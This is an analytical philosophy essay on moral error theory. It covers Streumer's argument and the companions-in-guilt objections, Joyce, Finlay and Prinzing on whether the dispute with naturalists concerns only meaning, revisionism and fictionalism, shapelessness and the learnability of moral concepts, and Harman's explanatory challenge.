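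In his more original objection, Stratton-Lake grants the principle. Even if "right" and Jackson's long predicate ascribe one property, it doesn't follow that the property is descriptive. When astronomers found out that Hesperus is Phosphorus, they learned that there was one planet, not two, but they couldn't tell from this alone what the planet was like. Chemists learned what water is like by studying it, not by noticing that two predicates were coextensive.

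Stratton-Lake thinks we have to ask how right acts resemble one another to find out what kind of property rightness is. He borrows an example from Henry Sidgwick, who could find no sensation common to the pleasures of eating, art, philosophy and company. Sidgwick thought these pleasures are alike in that the person who has them apprehends them, at least implicitly, as desirable. If Sidgwick was right, the descriptive word "pleasant" ascribes an evaluative property. Similarly, rightness may be the only thing that all right acts have in common, in which case the long predicate is just another name for rightness.

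Right acts do all satisfy the long predicate, but Stratton-Lake denies that this makes them alike. A green circle and a red square both satisfy "is green or square", one because of its colour and the other because of its shape, and greenness is nothing like squareness. This objection and Majors's similar one both depend on which moral theory is correct. Stratton-Lake admits that right acts would share a descriptive feature if a simple form of utilitarianism were true.

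Streumer can answer that "descriptive" is only a label. On his definition, any property ascribed by a descriptive predicate is descriptive, whatever its instances have in common. This protects his first premise but makes it less threatening, because a non-naturalist could agree that rightness is descriptive in this thin sense and still hold that it is something over and above the facts that make acts right. To rule this out, Streumer would need to show that no descriptive predicate could ascribe such a property. His objections to Boyd and Jackson don't show this, because they concern theories on which causes or people's opinions fix what "right" ascribes. Stratton-Lake need not accept any such theory, although he would then need another account of how "right" came to ascribe an irreducible property.

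### Reasons for belief

Nothing in Streumer's argument is specific to morality, so if it works, it also shows that nobody has a reason to believe anything. Many philosophers think this conclusion refutes any argument that leads to it. Their objection is known as "companions in guilt" because, in their view, reasons for belief share the feature that error theorists find suspicious in morality. In *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, Cosker-Rowland directs this objection at moral error theorists in particular.

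1. According to moral error theory, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no reasons for belief.
3. There are reasons for belief.
4. So there are categorical reasons, and moral error theory is false.

Cosker-Rowland supports the second step as the toast example did, by pointing out that evidence seems to give people reasons for belief regardless of what they want. The third step rests on the argument that anyone who knows something has a justification for believing it, and so a reason to believe it. Anyone who believes that there is thought knows that there is.

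Terence Cuneo had earlier argued in *The Normative Web* (2007) that denying the existence of reasons for belief either refutes itself or has two consequences: error theorists have no reason to believe their own theory, and there could be no arguments for anything.

Zhou and Borchert's *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* discusses three ways an error theorist can respond. Streumer accepts that moral reasons and reasons for belief are alike and gives up both. Jonas Olson and Christopher Cowie both try to keep reasons for belief.

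Olson argues that reasons for belief are reducible. In earlier work he reduced them to people's aims or the norms of a role, and in 2018 to the function of belief. If they depended on aims, they would vary with what people want. Cosker-Rowland describes Ella, who wants only peace of mind and can have it only by not thinking about her family. She has excellent evidence that her father has cancer. Believing it would serve none of her aims, but the evidence still seems to give her some reason to believe it. The appeal to function avoids this problem, since a belief formed without regard to the evidence could be defective whatever Ella wants, as a heart that doesn't pump is defective. But a heart can be defective without any reason being ignored, so Olson would have to say that Ella hasn't ignored a reason either, or explain how the function of belief can give her one.

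Zhou and Borchert go further and claim that even reasons based on aims contain something irreducible. If you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, you have a reason to read the textbook tonight. They think this reason involves a relation of favouring between your aim and the reading, and that nothing normative is left without it. Olson can reply, as with the boiled kettle, that the reason is just the fact that reading will help you get what you want.

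Cowie accepts that reasons for belief are categorical and that this makes them suspicious. But he thinks we should keep them, because denying them is self-defeating, whereas denying moral reasons is not. He compares reasons for belief to numbers, which a naturalist may find suspicious but accept because science can't do without them.

Zhou and Borchert answer with a story about Alice, who rejects both ghosts and ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. When science proves that there are ghosts, she can no longer reject ghouls for being spooky. Likewise, if some categorical reasons exist, we can't reject moral reasons for being categorical. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks categorical reasons are impossible, but it is less effective against an error theorist who thinks only that they are strange enough to need special support. Alice could still reasonably ask for better evidence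 of ghouls than of a new species of beetle. Zhou and Borchert consider a similar defence, on which categorical reasons are rare, and object that it makes no sense to call them rare, but an error theorist can ask for special support without counting categorical reasons.

### Can anyone believe it?

Streumer has two answers to the complaint that his theory undermines itself. The first, which Chevarie-Cossette (2019) quotes, is that the complaint shows only that *if* the theory is true, there is no reason to believe it. A person who doesn't yet believe the theory can accept this without concluding that there is no reason to believe it. A lack of reasons to believe the theory also wouldn't make it false, just as a distant planet may have a crater that nobody has any reason to believe in.

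His second answer is that nobody can believe the theory. In outline, he argues as follows.

1. The error theory implies that there is no reason to believe the error theory.
2. Anyone who fully understood and believed the theory would therefore believe that there is no reason to believe it.
3. Nobody can believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it.
4. So nobody who fully understands the theory can fully believe it.

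Much of the criticism concerns the third step. Lillehammer and Möller (2015), in *We can believe the Error Theory*, imagine a philosophy student who spends a week reading Hume on induction. She might become convinced that past sunrises give her no reason to expect another one and still believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. Streumer makes an exception for compulsive and deluded beliefs, and he might say that nobody can help expecting the sun to rise. But if the exception covers such an ordinary belief, it needs careful limits, because a philosopher who finds Streumer's premises compelling might be just as unable to resist his conclusion.

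Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini has also argued that people can believe the theory, and Streumer replied to her in *No, We Cannot* (2016). In *On Believing the Error Theory* (2014), Hyun and Sampson raise several objections to his argument and doubt that its conclusion would help error theorists.

In a blog post introducing his book, Streumer (2018) says that our inability to believe the error theory makes it more likely to be true, partly because this inability helps to answer objections. Many people find the theory incredible and take this as evidence that it is false. But if nobody could believe the theory even if it were true, the fact that it seems incredible is not much evidence against it.

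A simpler explanation of why people don't believe the error theory is that the arguments for it are not good enough. In *Reductivism, Nonreductivism and Incredulity About Streumer's Error Theory*, Laskowski (2018) argues that naturalists and non-naturalists both have compelling replies to Streumer, and that these replies are a strong reason to reject his diagnosis.

His diagnosis also protects the error theory less than it seems to. If Streumer is right, nobody could believe the error theory combined with the claim that grass is purple, but we could still refute the combination by looking at grass. Similarly, we can consider whether it is wrong to burn somebody alive for the reading light without first trying to believe that nothing is wrong. *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* argues along these lines that premises we can believe show that the arguments for the error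 theory can't all be sound.

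## Whether the error theorist and the naturalist disagree only about meaning

Streumer thinks nothing could make "wrong" ascribe a natural property. Other error theorists agree with their naturalist opponents about so much that it is hard to see what they still dispute. Suppose a landlord invents damage to a flat so that he can keep a departing tenant's deposit. Ruth and Omar agree about everything they could learn about the case by observation, including that the landlord lied, that he feels no regret, and that the tenant had to borrow money for food. They also agree that people have reasons only to do what serves their own ends, and that returning the deposit would have served none of the landlord's ends.

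Omar, a naturalist, says the landlord acted wrongly, because harming people for gain is one way of acting wrongly. Ruth, an error theorist, says no act is wrong. She thinks that if the act were wrong, the landlord would have had a reason to avoid it whatever he wanted, and that he had no such reason. She dislikes what he did as much as Omar does and supports the same law against it.

Ruth and Omar can't settle this by learning more about the landlord, because they disagree about what an act has to be like for "wrong" to apply to it. That is still a factual question, because it concerns what speakers commit themselves to when they use the word. But since the question is about speakers, it may seem that Ruth and Omar could end their dispute by using two different words.

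Some naturalists disagree with error theorists about more than meaning. Prinzing points out in *Metaethical Revisionism* that some philosophers claim to explain categorical reasons in natural terms. A naturalist of this kind thinks that the landlord had a reason to return the deposit regardless of what he wanted. Ruth denies this, so the two disagree about what reasons there are.

The property that a naturalist identifies with wrongness may also turn out not to exist. Woods (2017), in a review of Joyce's *Essays in Moral Skepticism*, describes Joyce's argument that some naturalists are error theorists by accident. If wrongness is a power to cause resentment in everybody, perhaps nothing has it, because people vary a great deal and some feel no resentment at unkindness. The dispute therefore seems most likely to be only about meaning when naturalists, like Omar, do without categorical reasons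 and identify wrongness with a property that plainly exists.

### Strictly and loosely speaking

If a fridge contains only a jar of mustard, "The fridge is empty" is strictly false, but most people would accept it from somebody looking for dinner. David Lewis thought that talk of values was similar. In a 1989 passage that Joyce quotes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral anti-realism, Lewis says that Mackie is strictly right, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition. Loosely speaking, however, the name "value" may go to something that "deserves it imperfectly". Lewis thought the choice between speaking strictly and loosely was "mainly a matter of temperament", and his own led him to vindicate talk of value.

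Two people who know there is a jar of mustard in the fridge seldom argue about whether the fridge is empty, because they can tell from their purpose how strictly to speak. Someone about to unplug and clean the fridge needs to know about the jar. It is harder to say what purpose Ruth and Omar could use to decide how strictly to use "wrong". Joyce concludes that if neither logic nor method requires one way of speaking, there may be no fact about whether the error theorist or the success theorist is correct.

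He develops the idea in *Metaethical pluralism* (2012), suggesting in the subtitle that moral naturalism and moral scepticism may both be "permissible positions". Woods finds this conclusion compelling and thinks philosophers can adopt either position, as long as they recognise that they are making an unforced decision about their concepts.

This indeterminacy differs from the kind that philosophers often find in moral questions themselves. Lillehammer, in *Projection, Indeterminacy and Moral Skepticism*, gives the example of a patient who could equally well have an aspirin or a paracetamol. There is no single right answer about which to give her, but giving her every pill in both bottles would certainly be wrong. If Joyce is right, it may be unsettled whether even the claim about giving her every pill is true.

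His suggestion depends on there being no fact about which commitments of a moral concept are non-negotiable, that is, which ones nobody can give up without changing the subject.

### Why atoms survived and phlogiston didn't

People stopped believing in witches and phlogiston when they found that nothing fitted the descriptions. But they still believed in atoms, once thought indivisible, after physicists had split them. Prinzing gives mass as another example of a concept that people revised. Physicists once held that no process changes the total mass of the things involved. They gave this up after Einstein, but they did not conclude that nothing has mass.

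Philosophers often explain the difference by saying that some features are core to a concept and others are peripheral. A witch needn't have warts or ride a broom, but she must have supernatural powers. In Prinzing's example, we could still be talking about God if we denied that he spoke to Moses on Mount Sinai, but probably not if we denied that he created the universe. These verdicts seem right, but the distinction does little to explain them. Indivisibility looked like a core feature of atoms, since "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable".

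Chemists could have kept the word "phlogiston" for whatever explains burning, and said that it enters burning objects instead of leaving them. They chose a new word, "oxygen", but it isn't obvious that keeping the old one would have been a mistake. In some such cases, the choice of word may have depended on convenience as much as on meaning.

Joyce counts an erroneous claim as essential to a concept if people couldn't use the concept in all or most of the same ways without it. Villagers could hardly have used witches to explain a failed harvest if their concept of a witch hadn't included magic. Joyce accepts that people can still use the concept of motion without the claim that motion is absolute. Drivers can talk about speed exactly as before after learning that a car moves only relative to something, such as the road.

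Joyce thinks that a morality without categorical reasons fails the test. People use moral talk to justify punishment, support feelings of guilt and resist temptation, and he expects that a concept with no authority over people who don't care would be too weak to do this. Prinzing replies that there is almost no evidence for this claim. When people try to make an offender feel guilty, for example, sympathy for the victim or the community's anger may be enough. Joyce calls the question largely empirical and says that the dispute between error theorists and success theorists will stay at a stalemate until somebody answers it.

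Prinzing distinguishes weak error theory, which holds that people could remove the error in moral concepts, from strong error theory, which holds that they couldn't. He reads Mackie as a weak error theorist, citing a 1976 remark that ethics needs "conceptual reform, rather than mere analysis of our present concepts". Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, suggests instead that Mackie thought only some moral judgements involve a commitment to objective values. The others would then contain no such error. Both readings, like Berker's, make Mackie much less radical than the error theorists who followed him.

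### Wrong relative to what?

Finlay (2010), in *Errors upon Errors*, argues that a commitment to categorical reasons isn't essential to moral talk. He agrees with Joyce that no such reasons exist. He writes that they hold "basically the same view about what kinds of things the world contains" but disagree about whether those things are enough to make some moral claims true.

On Finlay's theory, every "ought" is relative to some end. "You ought to take the 8:15" might mean that taking it is the way to reach work by nine. Speakers usually leave moral ends unstated, but the end might be general human wellbeing. "The landlord ought to have returned the deposit" would then mean roughly that returning it was the way to promote human wellbeing. That claim is true whatever the landlord wants, but it gives him a reason to act only if he cares about human wellbeing.

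Joyce answered with the example of a judge at the Nuremberg trials who tells Nazi defendants that their acts were wrong "according to our standards". People would feel that the judge had said far too little, and had drawn attention to his own side's attitudes when he should have talked about what the defendants did. Finlay agrees that the judge says too little. He explains that a speaker demands that his hearers share the end by leaving it unstated, and that naming it as ours removes the demand. But he denies that moral claims are about our attitudes. If the end is human wellbeing, the judge's claim is about what the defendants did to people, and it would be true whatever moral standards anybody held.

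Joyce also objected that Finlay had misidentified what his argument was about. He said his case for error theory concerns morality's authority, and that moral claims might be relative to something and still imply the kind of authority he finds suspicious. Finlay replies that an "ought" that is relative to an end has authority only over people who care about that end, so if moral claims are relative to ends, they don't imply that kind of authority.

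Finlay adds an argument from charity. A ship's wake and a fading siren both indicate motion relative to something, such as the sea or the listener. An error theorist who thought that "moving" meant "moving absolutely" would have to say that people notice this relative motion and then infer a kind of motion that doesn't exist, which would be an uncharitable account of what they think. Finlay says the same about morality. Raping a child and signing an order that permits torture are very different acts, but both are bad for ends that people care about. Confessions, shifty eyes and hunched backs, which people once took as signs of witchcraft, have nothing so significant in common, so he accepts an error theory about witches but not about moral claims.

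This shows that moral judgements usually respond to something real, which Joyce grants, but not that they ascribe nothing more. Joyce's islanders may also have responded to something real when they called corpses tapu. On Finlay's theory, if the defendant at the trial admitted that he had damaged human wellbeing but added that he had never cared about it, he would have accepted everything the judge asserted and rejected only the judge's demand. Many people would think that he was still denying something true.

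Finlay allows that people sometimes assume more authority than there is, and he thinks they are most likely to do so when they publicly condemn terrible crimes. But he asks error theorists to consider cases with lower stakes. Someone who tells a friend that it was wrong to read her sister's letters may mean only that it hurt the sister and betrayed her trust. Error theory may then be correct about some moral claims and not others, but one true moral claim, such as the one about the letters, would be enough to refute it as a general theory. Lillehammer similarly suggests that constructivists can treat dubious commitments in moral thought as faults in only some parts of it.

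### Does the same job make it the same concept?

Prinzing grants, for the sake of argument, that moral concepts involve categorical reasons and that no such reasons exist. He still rejects error theory, because he thinks people can revise the concepts. He adapts a story from Vargas about a man called Ivan, who believes that moral facts depend on God's commands and then becomes an atheist. For a while Ivan thinks there are no moral facts. But he still cares how he and others behave, and he notices that he could base most of his old judgements on other facts, perhaps facts about social arrangements that nobody could reasonably reject. He decides that he was mistaken about what moral facts depend on. Prinzing thinks this was the right response, and that we should respond to the error theorist in the same way.

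Ivan's critics may say that he now has a new concept and has kept only the word. Prinzing, in reply, identifies concepts by their function, so Ivan's revised concept is the same as the old one if it does the same job. Doing the same job here means having the same practical role, as "wrong" does on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth.

Whether Ivan passes the test depends on which job we consider. He can use his revised concept to decide what to do, to criticise others and to settle quarrels. But he probably also used the old one to assure himself that a tyrant no court could reach would still have to answer for his crimes, and he can't use the revised one for that. Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre suggested that moral concepts may have made sense only within a religious framework. If they were right, Ivan is still using moral concepts without the framework they needed to make sense.

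Prinzing thinks that anyone who used "God" for something other than an all-powerful creator would be changing the subject. But people also use the concept of God to find comfort and to bring a community together, and a group of atheists might use a revised concept for both purposes. To conclude that these atheists have changed the subject, Prinzing has to say that the concept's main function is to refer to a creator. An error theorist can then object that the main function of "wrong" is to refer to what people have reason to avoid regardless of their desires.

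So the test by function can settle the dispute only if both sides agree on how to describe the concept's function. But it replaces a question about the concept's essence with one about what people do with it, which researchers can investigate.

The test also depends on which reasons a reviser can appeal to. Cline (2018), in *The tale of a moderate normative skeptic*, argues that Joyce makes revision too easy. Because Joyce accepts reasons that depend on desires, a reviser can use them to build something close to morality, such as a set of rules that almost everyone has some reason to want others to follow. Cline thinks this favours revisionism over Joyce's error theory, and he invites Joyce to reject all normative reasons instead, as Streumer already does. If Streumer is right, nobody has any reason to follow the revised rules, and they are a much poorer substitute for morality.

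### What ordinary people think

In an influential 2008 study of lay opinion, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that somebody disagreed with them about a statement and asked whether the other person had to be mistaken. Participants tended to treat moral statements as more objective than statements about taste or convention, though this tendency was much weaker for contested subjects such as abortion. The later experiments about Dylan and his new knife used a similar question.

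Joyce and Prinzing both object that questions like this test for absolutism instead of what their designers intended. Absolutism is the view that the truth of a moral claim isn't relative to any person or group. It is separate from objectivity, as four possible beliefs about wrongness show.

| What a participant believes | Must one of two people who disagree be mistaken? | Does wrongness depend on attitudes? |
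|---|---|---|
| The same acts are wrong for everybody, whatever anyone thinks | Yes | No |
| An act is wrong if one ideal observer would disapprove of it | Yes | Yes |
| The universe assigns different duties to different castes | Not always | No |
| An act is wrong if the speaker's culture disapproves of it | Not always | Yes |

A researcher who asked only the question in the middle column couldn't tell the first participant from the second, or the third from the fourth. None of the four beliefs settles whether people have a reason to avoid wrongdoing regardless of what they want, which is the commitment at issue between Ruth and Omar. Prinzing counted around a dozen studies of lay metaethics, nearly all about absolutism. He found only one on categorical reasons, and it was unpublished.

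In 2020 Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to measure belief in objectivity more carefully, and their participants leaned strongly towards anti-realism. Everyday behaviour gives some support to this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people readily accept an expert's word about plate tectonics but feel uneasy about doing so on moral questions. But someone could accept or reject objective moral facts without having a settled view about categorical reasons.

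Prinzing suggests a more direct test, using Joyce's gladiator and Plato's story of Gyges, whose ring makes him invisible and lets him kill without being caught. Joyce expects people to say that Gyges, unlike the gladiator, has a reason to follow the rules. If they still said so after an interviewer made it clear that killing was in Gyges's interest, that would be evidence for Joyce's conceptual claim. A long conversation would be better than a questionnaire, because first answers can mislead. For example, somebody who defines birds as feathered animals that fly will correct herself when reminded of penguins.

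Even this wouldn't show that the commitment is non-negotiable. Nineteenth-century chemists might have told an interviewer that atoms were indivisible, but if somebody had then split one, they would have been wrong to conclude that there were no atoms. A more useful test, which Prinzing suggests in passing, would be to see how people respond to arguments that categorical reasons don't exist. If most of them accepted the arguments and went on calling Gyges's murders wrong, that would support Omar. It would support Ruth if they concluded that nothing is wrong, as people once concluded that there were no witches. Neither result would be decisive on Kalf's version of error theory, since he thinks wrongness could require categorical reasons even if ordinary speakers had no idea that it did.

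### If the evidence doesn't settle it

If researchers ran the experiment and people split evenly, or gave different answers on different days, the result would support Joyce's suggestion that there is no fact about which side is correct. For now, his suggestion is only a possibility. Philosophers have no accepted method for deciding what a concept requires, but there could still be a fact about it, just as there were facts about the distance to the stars before astronomers could measure it. The comparison isn't perfect, because what a word means presumably depends on how people use it or would use it. If none of those facts favoured either side, it would be hard to say what else could settle the question, apart from reference magnets.

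Moberger and Olson briefly criticise some of Joyce's ideas about what indeterminacy would imply. Their criticism aside, indeterminacy probably wouldn't produce a draw. If it is unsettled whether "wrong" requires a categorical reason, then "The landlord acted wrongly" is true on one acceptable use of the word and untrue on another. Some philosophers think that an imprecise sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable use of its words. By that standard, the sentence about the landlord isn't true, and neither is any other claim that ascribes a moral property and is true only by Omar's standards. So Ruth appears to win without showing that Omar misuses the word.

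But by the same standard Ruth can't truly say that the landlord did *not* act wrongly. If it is unsettled whether a man with little hair is bald, "He is bald" may not be true, but it doesn't follow that he isn't bald. Her own claim that nothing is wrong would be just as unsettled. She could keep a form of error theory on which moral words are too indeterminate for any claim that an act is wrong to be true. But this differs from the theory she began with, because it no longer depends on the claim that wrongness requires something that doesn't exist.

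### Revising, pretending and abolishing

If Ruth is right, or if the choice is open, people still have to decide how to talk. Abolitionists such as Richard Garner think we would be better off with almost no moral talk outside plays and jokes. Revisionists would keep using moral words without the commitment to categorical reasons. Fictionalists such as Joyce would keep that commitment but only pretend to believe it. Olson recommends that people carry on with their moral beliefs in everyday life.

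According to Woods, Joyce proposes that people start pretending; he doesn't claim that they already do. His reason is that a habit of treating some acts as forbidden may protect them from temptation. A shopkeeper who thinks of cheating as forbidden is less likely to talk herself into it on a bad day. Joyce acknowledges that it is for psychologists to determine whether pretending works as well as believing.

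Woods doubts that the pretence would work as Joyce describes. Somebody who crosses his fingers while making a promise has still promised, and a fictionalist who calls cheating wrong may likewise have asserted that it is wrong, whatever she privately intends. He also thinks people might not need the pretence. The rules of etiquette help people resist temptation, although hardly anyone pretends that those rules are objective. This suggests treating morality as a set of conventions, which is close to revisionism.

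Error theorists can be revisionists too. Kalf recommends that we start thinking of morality's normativity in a less robust way. He and Prinzing could therefore agree on how people should talk in future, but they would disagree about the past. On Prinzing's view, people who said in 1850 that slavery was wrong were right, though they may have misunderstood why. Error theorists have to say that nobody had yet said anything true by calling slavery wrong. Both sides can agree about everything slavery did to people and every reason anyone had to oppose it, so this disagreement seems to be about meaning.

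The practical options differ in more than wording. Suppose the landlord answers everyone's complaints by saying that he doesn't care about the tenant. The fictionalist says that he had a reason to return the deposit anyway, although she would deny this when doing philosophy. The revisionist says that he acted wrongly but admits that he may have had no reason to act otherwise. The abolitionist tells him what he did to the tenant and takes him to court. These three people have different beliefs, and over time they may behave differently.

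A revisionist and an abolitionist can differ very little. An abolitionist might invent the word "schmong" and give it the meaning that the revisionist gives to "wrong". The two would then have the same beliefs about every act. But if most people still understand "wrong" as a claim about categorical reasons, only the revisionist will mislead them.

The usual objection to revisionists is that they change the subject. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) quote Herman Cappelen's version, that people who give old words new extensions "simply change the topic" and leave the original questions unanswered. Prinzing replies in *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) that the objection fails if the old concept survives the revision. Kocurek argues in *What Topic Continuity Problem?* that people can sometimes stay on a topic even when they replace the concept, depending on what they replace and what the topic is.

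On this account, Omar needn't prove that his concept of wrongness is the traditional one. If he and Ruth were discussing how landlords should treat tenants' money and what to do about those who keep it, they can continue in either vocabulary. A new use of "wrong" won't help them if they were discussing whether the landlord had a reason, regardless of what he wanted, to return the deposit, but they agreed from the beginning that he had no such reason.

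## What it takes to learn a moral fact

Suppose a girl's grandfather tries to teach her which mushrooms are poisonous. He sorts a few dozen into two baskets, and after watching him she sorts new ones herself. She learns facts about poison only if some mushrooms are poisonous, the poisonous ones share a pattern she can pick up from a few dozen samples, and his sorting is connected with poison, for example because he remembers which mushrooms made people ill. If he instead follows a superstition about unlucky colours, she may copy him perfectly and still know nothing about poison.

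Learning a moral fact similarly requires that there be moral facts, that the learner be able to pick up their pattern from a finite number of cases, and that her evidence be connected with them. Error theorists deny that there are any moral facts. On their view, a child who learns to use "wrong" as adults do is like an islander's child who learns which things are called tapu. Both learn how people apply a word, but there is no moral fact for either of them to learn.

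Even if error theory is false, a learner may fail to meet the other two demands. Joyce thinks that moral beliefs could be true without being justified, or justified without being true. Diego Machuca, in an overview of moral scepticism, objects that error theorists can't regard their own moral beliefs as justified, since they think they have good evidence against them. But Machuca agrees that, for all a sceptic about justification knows, there might be moral facts.

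### Whether wrong acts have anything in common

Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite somebody to a party can all be cruel, whereas a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap usually isn't being cruel. Margaret Little, who gives these examples, thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers call this idea, which goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell, the shapelessness thesis. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen states it as the claim that the things an evaluative term applies to aren't unified by any real similarity that we could understand without evaluative terms.

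Jackson's long disjunctive predicate doesn't refute this thesis, because the predicate is a list, and two acts can be on the same list without being alike. McDowell's point was that supervenience guarantees there is such a list but doesn't guarantee any pattern in it. As Väyrynen notes, McDowell claimed only to remove a "prejudice" against the idea that there is no pattern, not to prove it.

The shapelessness thesis is also independent of the dispute between naturalists and non-naturalists. Moore could have rejected it, since he allowed that all good things might share a natural property, and a naturalist can accept it if they think that only a moral word refers to goodness. But shapelessness matters to a learner, because if wrong acts had no descriptive pattern, someone who knew only the descriptions of a thousand of them would have no basis for judging the next one.

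### The argument from learnability

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there has to be a pattern, because people do judge new cases. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains their argument using Wittgenstein's example of games. Tennis and chess may have nothing in common that every other game shares, but we learn the word "game" without encountering every game. After enough examples, we can say whether a new activity is a game or a borderline case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that we have recognized a pattern in the examples, even if it is complicated and has the form "this or that or the other". The same applies to moral words, since we also learn them from a finite number of cases.

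They support this by pointing out that moral judgements change in response to descriptive information. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we hear that she did it to save a life, and we change our minds. If we learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to thinking she acted wrongly. People also demand that others judge descriptively similar cases alike. For example, anyone who condemns contraception as unnatural has to explain why he doesn't condemn spectacles, which are also unnatural.

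Tsu collects several objections. In one, Jay Garfield argues that people could learn only a fairly short and clear pattern, and that if one existed, somebody would have stated it by now. I don't find this convincing, because people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. Another objection is based on Eleanor Rosch's work on concepts. People identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. But being similar enough to a typical example is also a pattern if we can measure the similarity descriptively, and in that case Rosch's results help Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

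Tsu points out that people consistently apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. He thinks being "jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial a similarity to count. It may be a trivial account of what unites jade, but it is enough for a learner, who can come to recognize each mineral from samples. She would fail only if the term covered a list so long and varied that she could not work out the rest from the items she had seen.

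McDowell's own explanation of how people learn moral words is harder to answer. He thinks we can apply a word to new cases because we share interests, feelings and a sense of what is outrageous, and the pattern may be visible only to someone who shares them. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. People brought up in a Chinese tradition would see this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common and still not understand why the word applied. In a passage that Väyrynen quotes, Debbie Roberts proposes a test. If an evaluative word had a matching descriptive pattern, an outsider could learn to apply it as insiders do without engaging with their evaluations, which she thinks is implausible.

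Väyrynen doubts that any of this is special to evaluation. It also seems impossible to say what painful things have in common without using the concept of pain. McNaughton and Rawling give the example of tin openers, physical objects that physicists have no reason to group together. But tin openers are easy to learn about because we can tell a newcomer what they are for, and she can understand this even if she never wants to open a tin. An outsider might similarly learn to apply "cruel" by studying what the insiders care about, as an anthropologist can master a dietary code that she doesn't follow.

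McDowell could answer that the outsider would have to describe the insiders' concerns in evaluative words, for example by saying that they pity those who *deserve* pity. If she could instead say whom they tend to pity, there would be a descriptive pattern, though it would include facts about the insiders as well as the acts. So the argument from learnability shows that there is a pattern people like us can pick up, but not that a learner with very different responses could find it by looking at the acts alone.

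### Sixteen kinds of act

Even if there is a descriptive pattern, a learner has to pick it out from many others that fit what she has seen. Suppose acts differ only in whether they hurt somebody, go against that person's will, profit the person who does them, and are secret. Four yes-or-no features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of act. Each kind may be wrong or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. If a teacher correctly labels ten kinds, 2⁶ = 64 sortings still agree with all ten labels, because each of the other six kinds may be wrong or not.

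Those 64 sortings include every combination of verdicts on the six unlabelled kinds, so each of these kinds is classed as wrong in 32 sortings and as not wrong in the other 32. The learner therefore learns nothing from the labels alone about a kind that the teacher hasn't labelled.

To see what else could help, suppose the teacher has labelled the following kinds.

- All four kinds of act that hurt somebody against their will are wrong.
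- Six of the eight kinds that don't go against anybody's will are not wrong. These include hurting a willing person in secret for profit, as a dentist with a famous patient might do.

The learner has no labels for harmless acts that go against somebody's will, such as sleeping in a stranger's spare room while he is away and leaving no trace. The table shows how many sortings remain, depending on which assumption she adds to the ten labels.

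| What the learner has to go on | Sortings left |
|---|---|
| No labels | 65,536 |
| Ten labels | 64 |
| Ten labels, and adding one of the four features never makes a wrong act acceptable | 6 |
| Ten labels, and at most two of the four features matter | 2 |

The two sortings in the last row correspond to the rules "An act is wrong if it goes against somebody's will" and "An act is wrong if it hurts somebody against their will". They classify all ten labelled kinds the same way but differ on the uninvited guest.

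A learner who prefers the simplest rule will choose the one about going against somebody's will, since it mentions one feature instead of two. But which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary. The rule about hurting people against their will would be just as short in a language with a single basic word for that. Tsu makes a similar complaint about Jackson, Pettit and Smith, whose argument relies on similarities between acts but doesn't say how to measure them.

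The assumption in the third row is a moral claim, because it says that profit, for example, never counts in an act's favour. Some philosophers deny that any feature works so uniformly. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who accepts shapelessness is committed to a radical holism, on which the moral effect of a feature can change with its context. A learner who took this seriously would have to give up the assumption and start again with 64 sortings. She might also share her teacher's feelings. If they would both resent the uninvited guest, she will probably call his behaviour wrong without considering any rules, and the teacher will agree.

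Observation alone couldn't show a learner which natural description matches "wrong", even if the learner saw every act anyone ever performed. Suppose nobody ever goes against another person's will without hurting them. Then "goes against somebody's will" and "hurts somebody against their will" apply to the same actual acts, but at most one of them applies to the same acts as "wrong" in every possible case. To choose between them, the learner has to judge an imaginary case, such as a guest who goes against somebody's will without hurting them.

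She may also have overlooked a feature, such as whether the other person is a child. A fifth yes-or-no feature makes 32 kinds of act and over four billion sortings. Each of her ten labels would then cover two kinds and might be correct for only one of them.

### Do moral facts explain anything we observe?

In 1977 Gilbert Harman asked whether moral facts help explain the moral judgements people make. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) presents his challenge as a comparison of two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, an apparatus in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks "There goes a proton". You see some hoodlums burning a cat and think "That's wrong". The best explanation of the physicist's observation includes a proton, but the best explanation of yours, according to Harman, is that you already believe cruelty to animals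 is wrong. To explain why you think so, we needn't suppose that it actually is wrong.

If moral facts explain none of our observations, it is hard to see how those observations could be evidence for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to resist this conclusion. Beliefs about mathematics seem justified even if numbers don't explain anything we see, so perhaps moral beliefs needn't pass Harman's test. We may also be entitled to believe in moral facts because we can't deliberate without them.

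Nicholas Sturgeon replied more directly in 1985 that moral facts do explain things. Historians cite Hitler's vices to explain his atrocities, and some say that slavery's injustice helped end it. Moral sceptics answer that a non-moral description would explain these events just as well. They would cite Hitler's hatreds and ambitions instead of his depravity, and the suffering and resistance of the enslaved instead of slavery's injustice.

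If wrongness is a natural property, this answer fails. We can replace "water" with "H2O" in an explanation of why a pipe burst, but that doesn't show that water had nothing to do with it. A naturalist can also argue that if the hoodlums' act had not been wrong, then by supervenience they would have had to be doing something different, such as feeding the cat, and you would not have thought "That's wrong". So your judgement seems to depend on whether the act is wrong.

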